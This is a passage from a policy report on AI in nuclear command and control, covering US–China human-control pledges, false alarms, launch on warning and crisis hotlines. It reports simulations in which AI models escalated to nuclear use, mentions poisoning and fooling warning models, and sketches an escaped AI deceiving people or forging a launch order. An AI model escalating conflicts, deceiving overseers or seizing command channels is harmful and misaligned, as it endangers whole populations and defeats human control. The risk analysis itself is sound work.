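President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two governments have described what they agreed on AI very differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account to the broadcaster CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also described detailed talks on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons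 to other states, according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026).

The Chinese readout, published by Xinhua, is broader and vaguer. Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout presents this as Xi's view, not a joint commitment, and does not mention military decisions or nuclear launch. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the same version in English.

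Trump's own description is closer to the Chinese one. He told NBC that he and Xi agreed that at least some minimal limits on superintelligence would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01.

Later reporting has not turned up an agreed text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published the following week, notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Washington and Beijing have held no official negotiations on the subject since Lima, and that AI in nuclear weapons did not come up when Putin joined the other two leaders in Shenzhen. A nuclear launch is a major military operation, so Bessent's version would include the 2024 pledge and extend it to conventional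 war, but for now its only basis is one official's memory of a conversation.

### Which part of a launch each pledge covers

A launch has three parts: preparing information and options for the leader, deciding, and carrying out the order. The main statements cover different parts.

| Statement | Preparing the information | Deciding | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the US, August 2022 | Yes, for "critical" actions | Implied | Yes, for "critical" actions |
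| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes, for "critical" actions | Implied | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | No | Implied | Yes |
| UN Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Yes, through "oversight" | Yes | Yes, through "oversight" |
| Russian report, May 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| US report, May 2026 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
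| Indian statement, October 2026 | No | Yes | No |

The word "informing" makes the largest difference because it requires people to take part in judging radar signals, writing intelligence summaries and drawing up options. Without it, a state could keep the pledge while automating everything that reaches the president.

The broader wording is still loose. In the 2022 versions, each government can choose which actions count as "critical". The 2026 American report omits that word, which might make the promise stricter or might not change its meaning. None of the statements sets a standard for involvement, so an analyst who spends an hour with the raw data and one who has ten seconds to click "accept" both count as involved. The UN's term, "oversight", could even describe a person who watches an automated system and steps in only when something looks wrong.

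### How a president could approve an AI's mistake

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. As an invented example, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting a limited war at sea. A uses AI to prepare information but has promised that only its president can order a launch.

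1. B drives its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them. A's image-analysis program learned mostly from exercises in which such a move came just before a simulated launch, so it labels the move "launch preparation".
2. A second program summarises B's radio traffic. It takes the first program's label as background, and so interprets an ambiguous phrase as an order to get ready to fire.
3. B launches a rocket to replace a lost communications satellite. A's warning program combines the heat of the launch with the two earlier reports and rates a nuclear attack as very likely.
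4. A planning program ranks three possible strikes by how many of B's missiles each would destroy. Its designers built it to compare strikes, so it does not list waiting as an option.
5. The president asks whether the evidence agrees. An adviser answers, truthfully, that three programs using three kinds of data all point to an attack. The president picks the first strike on the list, officers authenticate the order and crews carry it out.

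An analyst approved the output at each stage, but none had time to return to the original data.

The president's question did not help because the president would see three matching reports whether or not they were independent. Suppose the president initially puts the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, and each report is 20 times more likely if an attack is under way than if it is not. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, and raise the chance of an attack to about 89 per cent. In the extreme case where the second and third reports are based entirely on the first, they add no information, so the odds rise only 20-fold and the chance of an attack is about 2 per cent.

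A would have kept Biden and Xi's promise, because a person decided. It would have satisfied the human-action principle in Section 1638, because people executed the order. Whether it would have broken the 2022 promise depends on whether the analysts' hurried approvals count as "involvement".

The president could still have refused to believe the reports. Automation bias makes this less likely, and Kimball expects stress to worsen the bias. He also quotes Shanahan's warning that when AI merges many sources into a single picture, it "may create false confidence" in that picture. Some Chinese military researchers share this worry. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, relaying the New York Times investigation, describes a study in which researchers at two Chinese military institutes warned that algorithms could amplify false data in a crisis and lead commanders into disastrous decisions. The newspaper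 also quotes Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, as saying that no state had handed AI the launch button, but that AI systems were now shaping the information and analysis behind a launch decision.

The people who make these judgments know command systems well, but none has measured how often an officer would defer to AI in a real nuclear crisis. It is also hard to establish how much AI these systems use today. The head of US Strategic Command, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large streams of data. His description could cover anything from sorting satellite images in peacetime to assessing a missile warning.

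### AI models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what AI models do in the role of leader. The study with the 95 per cent figure came from Kenneth Payne of King's College London in February 2026. He had three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

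The 95 per cent figure is the share of games (20 of 21) in which a model used at least one tactical nuclear weapon, a type meant for the battlefield. It is not the share of turns on which models chose nuclear weapons, or of games that ended with cities destroyed. Strategic nuclear attacks, which target an enemy's homeland, were rare. No model chose to give in fully to its opponent, however badly it was losing.

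Asia Financial describes an earlier experiment, reported in January 2024, in which five AI models behaved similarly in conflict simulations. The models tended to escalate, and some used nuclear weapons without warning. One of them, a version of GPT-4 not yet trained with human feedback, produced this explanation for its decision: "We have it! Let's use it!"

These results are a good reason not to give a general-purpose chatbot authority over nuclear weapons, but they are much weaker evidence of how AI would behave in real command. The models were playing a fictional leader in a game built around escalation, and may have treated it as fiction. No officers questioned their choices, and no real population was at risk. The 95 per cent figure alone does not establish whether human players would have been more cautious under the same rules. A program that assesses radar signals has a different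 task, and could be dangerous without any tendency to escalate, like the program in step 3 of the scenario.

### The objection that no leader would delegate

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the pledges achieve much. Leaders guard the power to use nuclear weapons more closely than almost any other, and giving it to a machine would mean giving up control over their own survival. On this view, the pledges only rule out something leaders would already refuse to do. Britain, France and the United States came close to conceding this in 2022, when they described their pledge as consistent with long-standing policy.

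The objection is persuasive for ordinary times, but less so for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. That fear led Soviet officials to build Perimeter, and some of them to want a fully automatic version. A leader in that position might delegate the launch decision to ensure retaliation after their death. A public pledge would not physically prevent this, but it would give officials and allies grounds to object while the system was still a proposal. It could also reassure a rival, but only as far as the rival believed it.

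The objection also applies only to promises about the launch decision itself. A promise about using AI to inform that decision restricts something armed forces want to do, which is to process warnings and draw up options faster. In 2024 the head of Strategic Command said that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence.

There is a reasonable case for some of these uses. People cannot read raw data from dozens of sensors in a few minutes, so software already filters what they see. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) argues that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. If AI had identified satellite launches more reliably than current software does, the president in the scenario would have faced fewer false alarms. Robert Peters's proposal for AI forecasts of China's reactions is compatible with every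 pledge in the table, provided analysts take a real part in producing the forecasts.

Forecasting nuclear war is a poor use of AI. Weather forecasters can check thousands of predictions against what happened and adjust their models. Nuclear forecasters have no record of nuclear exchanges to check against, so a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of retaliation would look far more precise than the evidence allows. Planners in peacetime would have months to challenge that number, but a president in a crisis probably would not, and might treat it as a measurement.

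### Turning a promise into a safeguard

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the association's journal, calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. Kimball set out several in July 2026 at an assembly on AI and nuclear war, attended by Nobel laureates and other experts, at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. He called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient.

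His first proposal applies his idea of firebreaks to early warning. AI that assists with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. This separation would reliably stop a machine from launching a missile by itself, and engineers could test it. A false alarm could still appear on an officer's screen, however. The separation would have made no difference in the scenario, where people themselves passed the error from early warning to launch.

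Kimball would also forbid AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new ones after a nuclear war has begun. The ban would remove the planning program in step 4 and leave officers to draw up the options, including waiting, but it would not correct the earlier false warning.

The main problem in the scenario was that one error reached the president through three reports. To guard against this, a state could keep at least one source of evidence that does not pass through the same AI, and require every report to list the other reports it relied on. The adviser could then have told the president that all three reports depended partly on one label. These measures would slow the process somewhat and require extra staff, but they would not require an agreement with a rival.

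Audits could show whether human checks work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its nuclear systems with AI in mind. Such a review could plant false reports during exercises and count how many the officers catch. Suppose officers catch 90 per cent of false alarms from the current software, but only 50 per cent of those from a more convincing AI system. They would miss five times the share, so the AI would have to produce less than a fifth as many false alarms for fewer to get through. These figures are invented, but an air force could measure the real ones. Exercises would probably overstate how alert officers are on an ordinary night, because the officers would know that a test was likely.

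Other states would still have to take the results on trust. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in NC3 and how they limit the danger. Governments would omit anything they considered secret, and the UN vote suggests that many would resist this arrangement. Even incomplete reports would help if they established basic facts, such as whether an analyst must examine the original sensor data before a warning reaches the president. The Arms Control Association says the major nuclear powers are holding no talks on how to put the principle into practice.

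### Protection against other AI catastrophes

The existing pledges reduce AI risk almost entirely by making an AI-caused nuclear war less likely. Pledges that cover only the launch decision probably reduce that risk only slightly, since no state is known to be planning to delegate the decision to AI. A pledge about the information used to make the decision could reduce the risk considerably more, if governments backed it with separate sources and tested human checks.

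A nuclear pledge does nothing about engineered pathogens or failing power grids. It helps slightly against loss of control over AI because, as with a ban on automated retaliation, an escaped AI system would have to deceive people to cause a launch.

Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement would apply more broadly, which matters because AI could escalate a conventional war long before anyone considered a nuclear launch. Requiring a person to approve every major operation might interrupt that escalation, although that person, like the president in the scenario, would be relying on information shaped by AI. Xi's call to keep all AI under human control is wide enough to include runaway systems in civilian laboratories. But neither government has attached any rule or test to it, and keeping control may be technically harder than it sounds. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer,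 wrote three days after the Shenzhen meeting that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people.

The pledges might also help by setting a precedent. The Lima statement was the first agreement between the United States and China to cover both nuclear arms and AI, and it showed that the two governments could agree on one thing AI should not do. Supporters hope this will make further limits easier to negotiate. Two years later, the two governments have not held official talks on carrying out the statement.

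## Ending launch on warning

The United States and Russia keep hundreds of nuclear weapons on missiles that crews can fire within minutes. Launch on warning means that a president who believed an attack was coming could launch them before enemy warheads arrived. A country that ended launch on warning would wait for stronger proof, which in most proposals is a nuclear explosion on its own soil. A false alarm caused by a faulty chip, a cloud or an AI system could then no longer lead straight to nuclear war.

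Specialists use the related term "launch under attack" in different ways. Peter Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, applies it to a launch after the first nuclear explosions. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, apply it to a launch after both satellites and radar have indicated an attack. Here, "launch on warning" covers any launch before the first explosion.

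### From detection to decision

American officials would have to fit these steps into the 30 minutes or so before a land-based missile arrived from Russia:

1. Detection. Infrared satellites pick up the missile's hot exhaust about a minute after launch, according to a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020).
2. First assessment. Duty officers hold a Missile Display Conference, a call in which command centres compare what they see. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) receives data from all the warning sensors. Such calls were routine around 1980, when there were at least 1,500 a year.
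3. Confirmation. Radars detect the warheads roughly 15 minutes before impact. If they support the satellite data, officers call a Threat Assessment Conference, which can include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
4. Decision. A Missile Attack Conference brings in the president. Bruce Blair, who once served as a missile launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most 10 minutes to decide.
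5. Launch. Land-based missiles leave their silos about two minutes after the order, and submarines need about 12, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Nobody can recall a missile in flight.

A launch from a submarine near the coast could shorten the whole sequence to a few minutes. Barrett and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, leaders would have effectively no time left to decide.

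The United States adopted launch on warning in 1979, according to War on the Rocks. A 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had already called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles (National Security Archive, 2019). Washington no longer states when it would fire. Hays explains that American plans include options to launch on warning, launch after the first explosions or wait out the attack, and that officials deliberately keep rivals guessing.

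Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. The Soviet Union relied more on absorbing an attack before retaliating, as Podvig explains in his work on Perimeter. China traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles, but the Pentagon has reported for several years that it is moving toward launch on warning. Britain and France depend mainly on submarines at sea and have no comparable need to fire quickly.

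### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack. Test software simulating such an attack had somehow fed into the live warning display. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a night-time call reporting 250 missiles and then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The story comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack. The president's airborne command post had already taken off without him by then.

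The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted much longer. To check that its lines to the other command centres worked, NORAD constantly sent them a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. A failing 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, then 18 seconds later it showed 200, and within about two minutes bomber crews had orders to start their engines. NORAD reported after three minutes that no sensor had detected a launch. Officers nonetheless called a Threat Assessment Conference 21 minutes later, and the alert ended only after 33 minutes. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and crews started their engines again.

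On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missile launches. The cause was probably sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty commander, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles, and reported a false alarm. He later told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he knew he was right. At least three more levels of command stood between Petrov and any decision to launch, so he probably did not prevent a war on his own.

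The last of the four alarms was caused by a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Its flight resembled that of an American Trident missile to Russian radar operators. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the radar crew never received the notice, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, but officials recognised the mistake within minutes. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) disputes a former CIA official's claim that this was the most dangerous moment of the missile age.

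Analysts dispute how close these alarms came to causing a war. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, a defence of land-based missiles, rejects the claim that the American alarms nearly caused one. He has a point, because no president had to decide anything during the alarms of 1979 and 1980. But none of the four alarms came during an acute crisis between the two countries. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms could have been far more dangerous if political tension had been higher or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests.

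The 1980 case is also mixed evidence on whether people would use extra time well. Officers could see that satellite and radar data showed no attack, but they still followed their checklists for half an hour. Podvig suggests imagining the same officers reading an assessment by an advanced AI system. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

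### How AI could add or remove false alarms

Warning systems misclassify objects even without AI. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, which led to a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. AI could make similar mistakes in situations unlike its training data. An adversary might also cause them deliberately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists two methods: corrupting the training data and crafting inputs that fool a finished model.

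Attackers could instead break into the network behind the sensors. The faulty chip of 1980 changed data after NORAD had analysed it, and an intruder could do the same. Two American senators who investigated the incident worried that an enemy might insert false data to confuse the whole system. AI that finds software flaws would make such an intrusion easier, though defenders could use it to find and fix them first.

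AI might also leave less time to catch an error. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI-guided glide weapons could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10, because they can steer around radars. That probably overstates the effect on a country with warning satellites, because the satellites would still detect the rocket that lifts the weapon. The weapons would interfere more with confirming an attack than with detecting it, since officers might not know where a weapon was going until late in its flight.

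On the other hand, AI could compare more data than people can and reject more harmless signals. A model trained on years of images of sunlit clouds might have recognised the 1983 reflections, and one with access to launch notices might have identified the Norwegian rocket. Hays argues that clearer warning data would give more people more time to confer. Simpler repairs can work too. After 1983, Soviet engineers added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle and improved the software that filtered out reflections. Nobody can test any of these systems against a real mass attack, so any measure of how well they would detect one will always be partly an estimate.

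### The chance that an alarm is real

Even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it would give about 100 false alarms and, on average, one real one. The exact calculation divides the chance of a true alarm by the chance of any alarm:

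(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

An alarm is therefore real about 1 per cent of the time. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the figure would still be only about 9 per cent. The same systems give very different results in a crisis, when the chance of attack on a given day might be 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarm on 1 day in 1,000 | False alarm on 1 day in 10,000 |
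|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (ordinary day) | Alarm is real about 1% of the time | About 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | About 50% | About 91% |

Leaders could cancel the gain by trusting the better system more, as in the earlier example of officers who catch fewer of a convincing AI system's errors. If false alarms became ten times rarer but leaders would launch on one in 50 of them instead of one in 1,000, the risk of a mistaken launch would double.

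The crisis figures strengthen the case for launching on warning, since an alarm that is 91 per cent likely to be real deserves to be taken seriously. But the figures depend on false alarms being no more common in a crisis than at other times. Rivals move forces, jam sensors and attack networks in a crisis, all of which can cause false alarms. Doubling the better system's false-alarm rate would lower the 91 per cent to about 83.

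Adding a second sensor would help far more than making the first one more accurate, if the two sensors' errors were unrelated. If radar had the same error rates as the original satellite system, an alarm from both sensors on an ordinary day would be real about 91 per cent of the time. Waiting is valuable because it gives evidence from a second sensor time to arrive.

### Policy, procedure and hardware

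A government could end launch on warning just by changing its plans. A president would tell the armed forces to stop preparing to fire before incoming warheads land, and to remove that option from the nuclear briefing. This needs no treaty and could happen quickly. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) recommended it, and argued that an American decision might also influence China, whose generals had begun to call for putting missiles on alert. But the missiles would remain as ready to launch as before, so a frightened president could reverse the decision within minutes, and rivals could not check whether it was still in force.

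Procedural delay is a more limited measure, since it makes a launch before impact harder but still permits it. Commanders could be required to wait for two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, or to get a second official's agreement. After the alarms of June 1980, the American Joint Chiefs adopted a limited rule of this sort, ordering that forces not move to higher readiness on computer-generated warnings without confirmation, according to a declassified history published by the National Security Archive. Submarines could also patrol farther from the other side's coast, which would lengthen their missiles' flight.

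Physical de-alerting changes the weapons themselves. Crews could store warheads away from missiles, remove a part needed for launch, or fit safety pins that someone has to pull out by hand at each silo. Restoring readiness might take hours, days or weeks, depending on the method. This option offers the strongest protection against a rushed decision, and opponents object to it most.

### Estimates of the risk

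Barrett and colleagues published the most detailed public model of an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together for a system to fail. For a launch to happen, there must be a false indication of attack, officers must pass it to the president, and the president must order the launch. The model multiplies the yearly rate of each kind of alarm by the probability that every later safeguard fails, then adds the results. If the total rate is *x* per year, the chance of at least one such launch in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*).

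The researchers took false-alarm rates from American data for 1977 to 1983. They assumed that a US–Russia crisis most likely begins about once in 50 years and lasts from 13 to 30 days. Because many inputs are uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The chance of inadvertent war averaged 2 per cent per year, with a median of 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When they assumed leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent.

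The least certain input is how leaders would respond to such an alarm, because they have almost never faced one. The model starts by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and lowers its estimate each time leaders hold fire. After one such case, it still gives an average one-in-three chance that they would launch the next time, which seems high. The paper warns that some inputs are probably too high, but adds that the model also leaves out many ways a war could start. Half a century without an inadvertent war would be unsurprising if the risk were 2 per cent a year (a chance of about 36 per cent), but quite surprising if it were 7 per cent (about 3 per cent).

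The model is more useful for comparing measures. If both countries kept their submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If both lowered their alert level half the time, it would fall to 0.5 per cent, or to 0.7 per cent if only one did. The estimates for lower alert levels follow almost directly from the model's assumption that a country at lowered alert would not respond to a false alarm. Reducing the number of false alarms lowers the risk less than proportionately, because with fewer harmless alarms in the past, there is less evidence that officers would stop the next one.

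An earlier model by Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance that a serious false alarm would go unresolved during a crisis, but not how often crises would occur. In 2016 the research organisation RAND found that the US government did not appear to use any method consistently to assess this risk.

### Objections and replies

Critics worry most about a race to re-alert. If both sides had stored their warheads, the first to reinstall them during a crisis could gain an advantage, and the other might see this as preparation for an attack. Podvig proposed the half-time lowered alert partly to address this problem. Each side would secretly lower and raise its alert level, so an attacker could never know when the other side was unready. Removing launch on warning from the plans avoids the problem because the missiles stay ready.

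The vulnerability of silos is a more direct argument for firing early. The United States keeps about 400 missiles in fixed silos whose locations Russia knows, and a president who waited might lose most of them. But an opinion article in HuffPost, citing support from former defence secretary William Perry, argued that submarines and bombers would deter an attack even if the United States gave up launch on warning or the silos themselves. The argument is convincing for submarines already at sea but weaker for bombers, which need warning to escape their bases, and for Russia, which relies more heavily on land-based missiles.

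Verification is difficult for every option. Inspectors could count stored warheads but might not notice a quick return to readiness at every site. Barrett and colleagues think countries could partly verify where submarines patrol, but showing a rival even their rough location gives up some of the secrecy that protects them. In a summary of their model, the researchers said governments should study the effect on deliberate war before adopting either measure they had tested, because a step that prevents mistakes could also weaken deterrence.

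American law is another obstacle. Congress has repeatedly used its annual defence acts to bar the Pentagon from reducing the alert level or responsiveness of land-based missiles, or from deploying fewer than 400 of them. These bans rule out putting the missiles' warheads in storage or pinning their silos. They leave a president more freedom to change when he would use the missiles, although opponents could argue that slower procedures also make the missiles less responsive.

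### Policy in 2026

None of the three largest nuclear powers has given up the option to launch on warning. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack, but kept the ability to do it. The UN General Assembly has called for lower readiness several times since 2007, but neither the United States nor Russia has complied. China appears to be moving toward higher readiness, and a new warning system could add to the danger at first because, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, false alarms have historically been more common early in a system's life.

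In September 2026 Kimball urged nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation and to declare that their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. He saw little chance of progress without sustained talks, which the Trump administration had not pursued constructively with either Russia or China. In Shenzhen the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which would be an obvious place to discuss alert levels if it begins.

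### AI dangers it would block and leave open

Ending launch on warning works best against a false report of incoming missiles. The cause of the report would matter little, whether an AI model misread a satellite image, an adversary fooled the sensors or an intruder altered the network, because the country would wait for an explosion before retaliating and none would come. This protects against AI errors that nobody has foreseen. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons protect poorly against such errors if those humans see only the false report.

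A policy change would not stop a forged launch order. If an AI system gained access to the command network and sent crews an order that passed their checks, the crews could still launch missiles that were on alert. Physical de-alerting would help, since a warhead kept in storage cannot be attached by sending a message. It would give more protection against loss of control over AI than the other two options, though only where nuclear weapons are involved.

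Ending launch on warning would still leave several routes to nuclear war. AI could escalate a conventional conflict until a leader chose to use nuclear weapons first, or produce false intelligence that persuaded a leader to strike before any missile alarm. AI-made evidence could also mislead people into blaming a rival state for an explosion that terrorists had caused. If AI made submarines much easier to find, the case for launching on warning would grow stronger.

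## Crisis hotlines, from Moscow in 1963 to the US–China channel for AI incidents

A hotline is a communication link that governments set up in advance so their leaders or armed forces can reach each other in an emergency. Washington and Moscow opened the best-known one in 1963. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, and the press soon called it an AI hotline. The evidence that hotlines have prevented wars is weak, despite their good reputation.

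### What a hotline is for

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages to Moscow by telegram, and its staff could only hope the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office. At one point the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied to President Kennedy over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. The hotline that followed was a teletype, a machine that prints typed messages, rather than the red telephone many people imagine. Officials thought live conversation through interpreters would lead to more mistakes and more angry exchanges.

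Leaders can use a hotline to manage a crisis before any fighting starts, for example by explaining that a missile has strayed off course. Once a war has begun, they can use it to tell each other what limits they intend to keep, and later to agree on how to end the war.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, suggested a direct communication link in 1958. He began his argument with tacit bargaining, in which each side must infer from the other's actions where it intends to stop. People who cannot talk tend to settle on a conspicuous limit, such as a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Once a war turns nuclear, it may grow much larger before it reaches another conspicuous limit.

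Suppose two states have each destroyed two of the other's naval bases with nuclear weapons. Both would rather stop than lose their cities, but two bases is not an obvious place to stop, and each may mistake the other's pause for preparation for another strike. If they can talk, one can offer to stop at two bases if the other does. They can agree on any limit, including one that neither side would have guessed. The offer could be a trick, but the other side could test it by holding fire for a few hours.

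### Evidence from past crises

A study by Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, found little evidence that hotlines work. The best-documented case is the Six Day War of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours, because every message Washington and Moscow exchanged over the hotline is now public. The study classed 85.7 per cent of these messages as crisis management, 4.8 per cent as threats or escalation, and 9.5 per cent as mixed or unclear. Those percentages match 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21.

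The coding reflects what the senders seemed to intend, and a single message could matter more than the other 20. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Johnson exchanged tense messages. The Australian defence scholar Desmond Ball thought this exchange may have prevented a confrontation between the superpowers. The American scholar Steven Miller, writing about the same messages, concluded that the hotline had made the crisis worse at a critical moment.

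On 28 December 1984, a Soviet missile launched by mistake seemed to be heading for Hamburg but crashed in Finland. Moscow reportedly used the hotline to warn Washington, which would be an ideal use of it, but Ball's account appears to rest on a British tabloid. In November 1983, Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise called Able Archer as possible preparation for an attack, and neither side is known to have used the hotline. India and Pakistan reportedly did not use their own hotline in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and Pakistan prepared to retaliate.

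Nobody knows how these crises would have gone without the hotline, or if someone had used it in the cases where nobody did. Governments that get on well enough to set up a hotline may also be better at settling disputes, so even a strong correlation between hotlines and peace would prove little. Governments also keep many uses secret. Founders Pledge suggests running war games in which researchers randomly choose which teams get a working hotline, and estimates that each game would cost $25,000 to $50,000. The games would let researchers compare similar crises with and without a hotline, though players would not feel the fear of a real crisis.

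Leaders can now call each other on ordinary phones, so speed is no longer a hotline's main advantage. President Trump once gave the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, a direct number. A message on a dedicated link still shows that the sender considers the matter grave. It is also harder to fake, which matters more now that AI can imitate a leader's voice. But anyone who broke into the link could send false messages that the receiver would be inclined to believe.

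### Calls that China did not answer

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American officials tried repeatedly to reach China's leaders over a link the two countries had set up a few years earlier, and got no response. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said that "it is sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone". Two decades later Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy for President Biden, complained that hotlines to China had rung "kind of endlessly in empty rooms".

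Outsiders can only guess why Chinese officials have left hotline calls unanswered. Officials may need to agree on a position before any of them can speak, or they may see a hotline as a way to gain the upper hand in a crisis. A government that has publicly broken off contact would also undercut its protest by taking the call. In that situation, mid-level officials who already know their counterparts can explain what a leader meant, and may be more useful than a hotline between presidents.

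The main nuclear rivals already have hotlines, so Founders Pledge would rather fund research and talks on why China does not answer than pay for new lines. The AI channel could have the same problem, however good its equipment.

### Communication during a nuclear war

No government has ever had to use a hotline to limit or end a nuclear war, and the equipment might not survive long enough to be used in one. The Washington–Moscow link began as a cable, which a Finnish farmer cut with his plough in 1965. It moved to satellites in 1971, and the two governments added fax in 1984 and email in 2008. Its terminals are in or near capitals that would be among the first targets. Attacks on satellites or computer networks could also cut the link, as could the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, which damages electronics.

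Ball wrote in 1991 that the link was not built to work in a war. He found it ironic that the link would probably fail just before the stage of a nuclear war in which most people would die. The technical details are secret, so his assessment may be out of date.

Founders Pledge used a rough calculation to show how much a tougher link might be worth. It assumed a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, and a one-in-five chance that such a war would become all-out. A limited war would kill 1 million people and an all-out war 1 billion. If the better hotline prevented one escalation in a thousand, the chance of a war becoming all-out would fall from 20 to 19.98 per cent, a drop of 0.0002. The expected saving would be:

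0.01 × 0.0002 × 999,000,000 ≈ 2,000 lives a year

One in a thousand is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. The effect could even be harmful, because leaders who expect to lose contact might be more reluctant to escalate.

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed CATALINK, a communications link that would keep working when other networks had failed or been hacked. It would connect several states at once, whereas most hotlines connect two. For example, if India and Pakistan fought a nuclear war that disabled satellites, the United States, Russia and China could use it to assure one another that they were staying out. The designers also intend it for disasters such as pandemics and reactor meltdowns, so governments could use it if AI caused ordinary communications to fail.

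Governments would have to adopt CATALINK first, and they rarely change these systems. The Washington–Moscow link had three publicly known upgrades in its first 59 years. A more resilient link also wouldn't help if a government chose not to reply.

### The US–China agreement of September 2026

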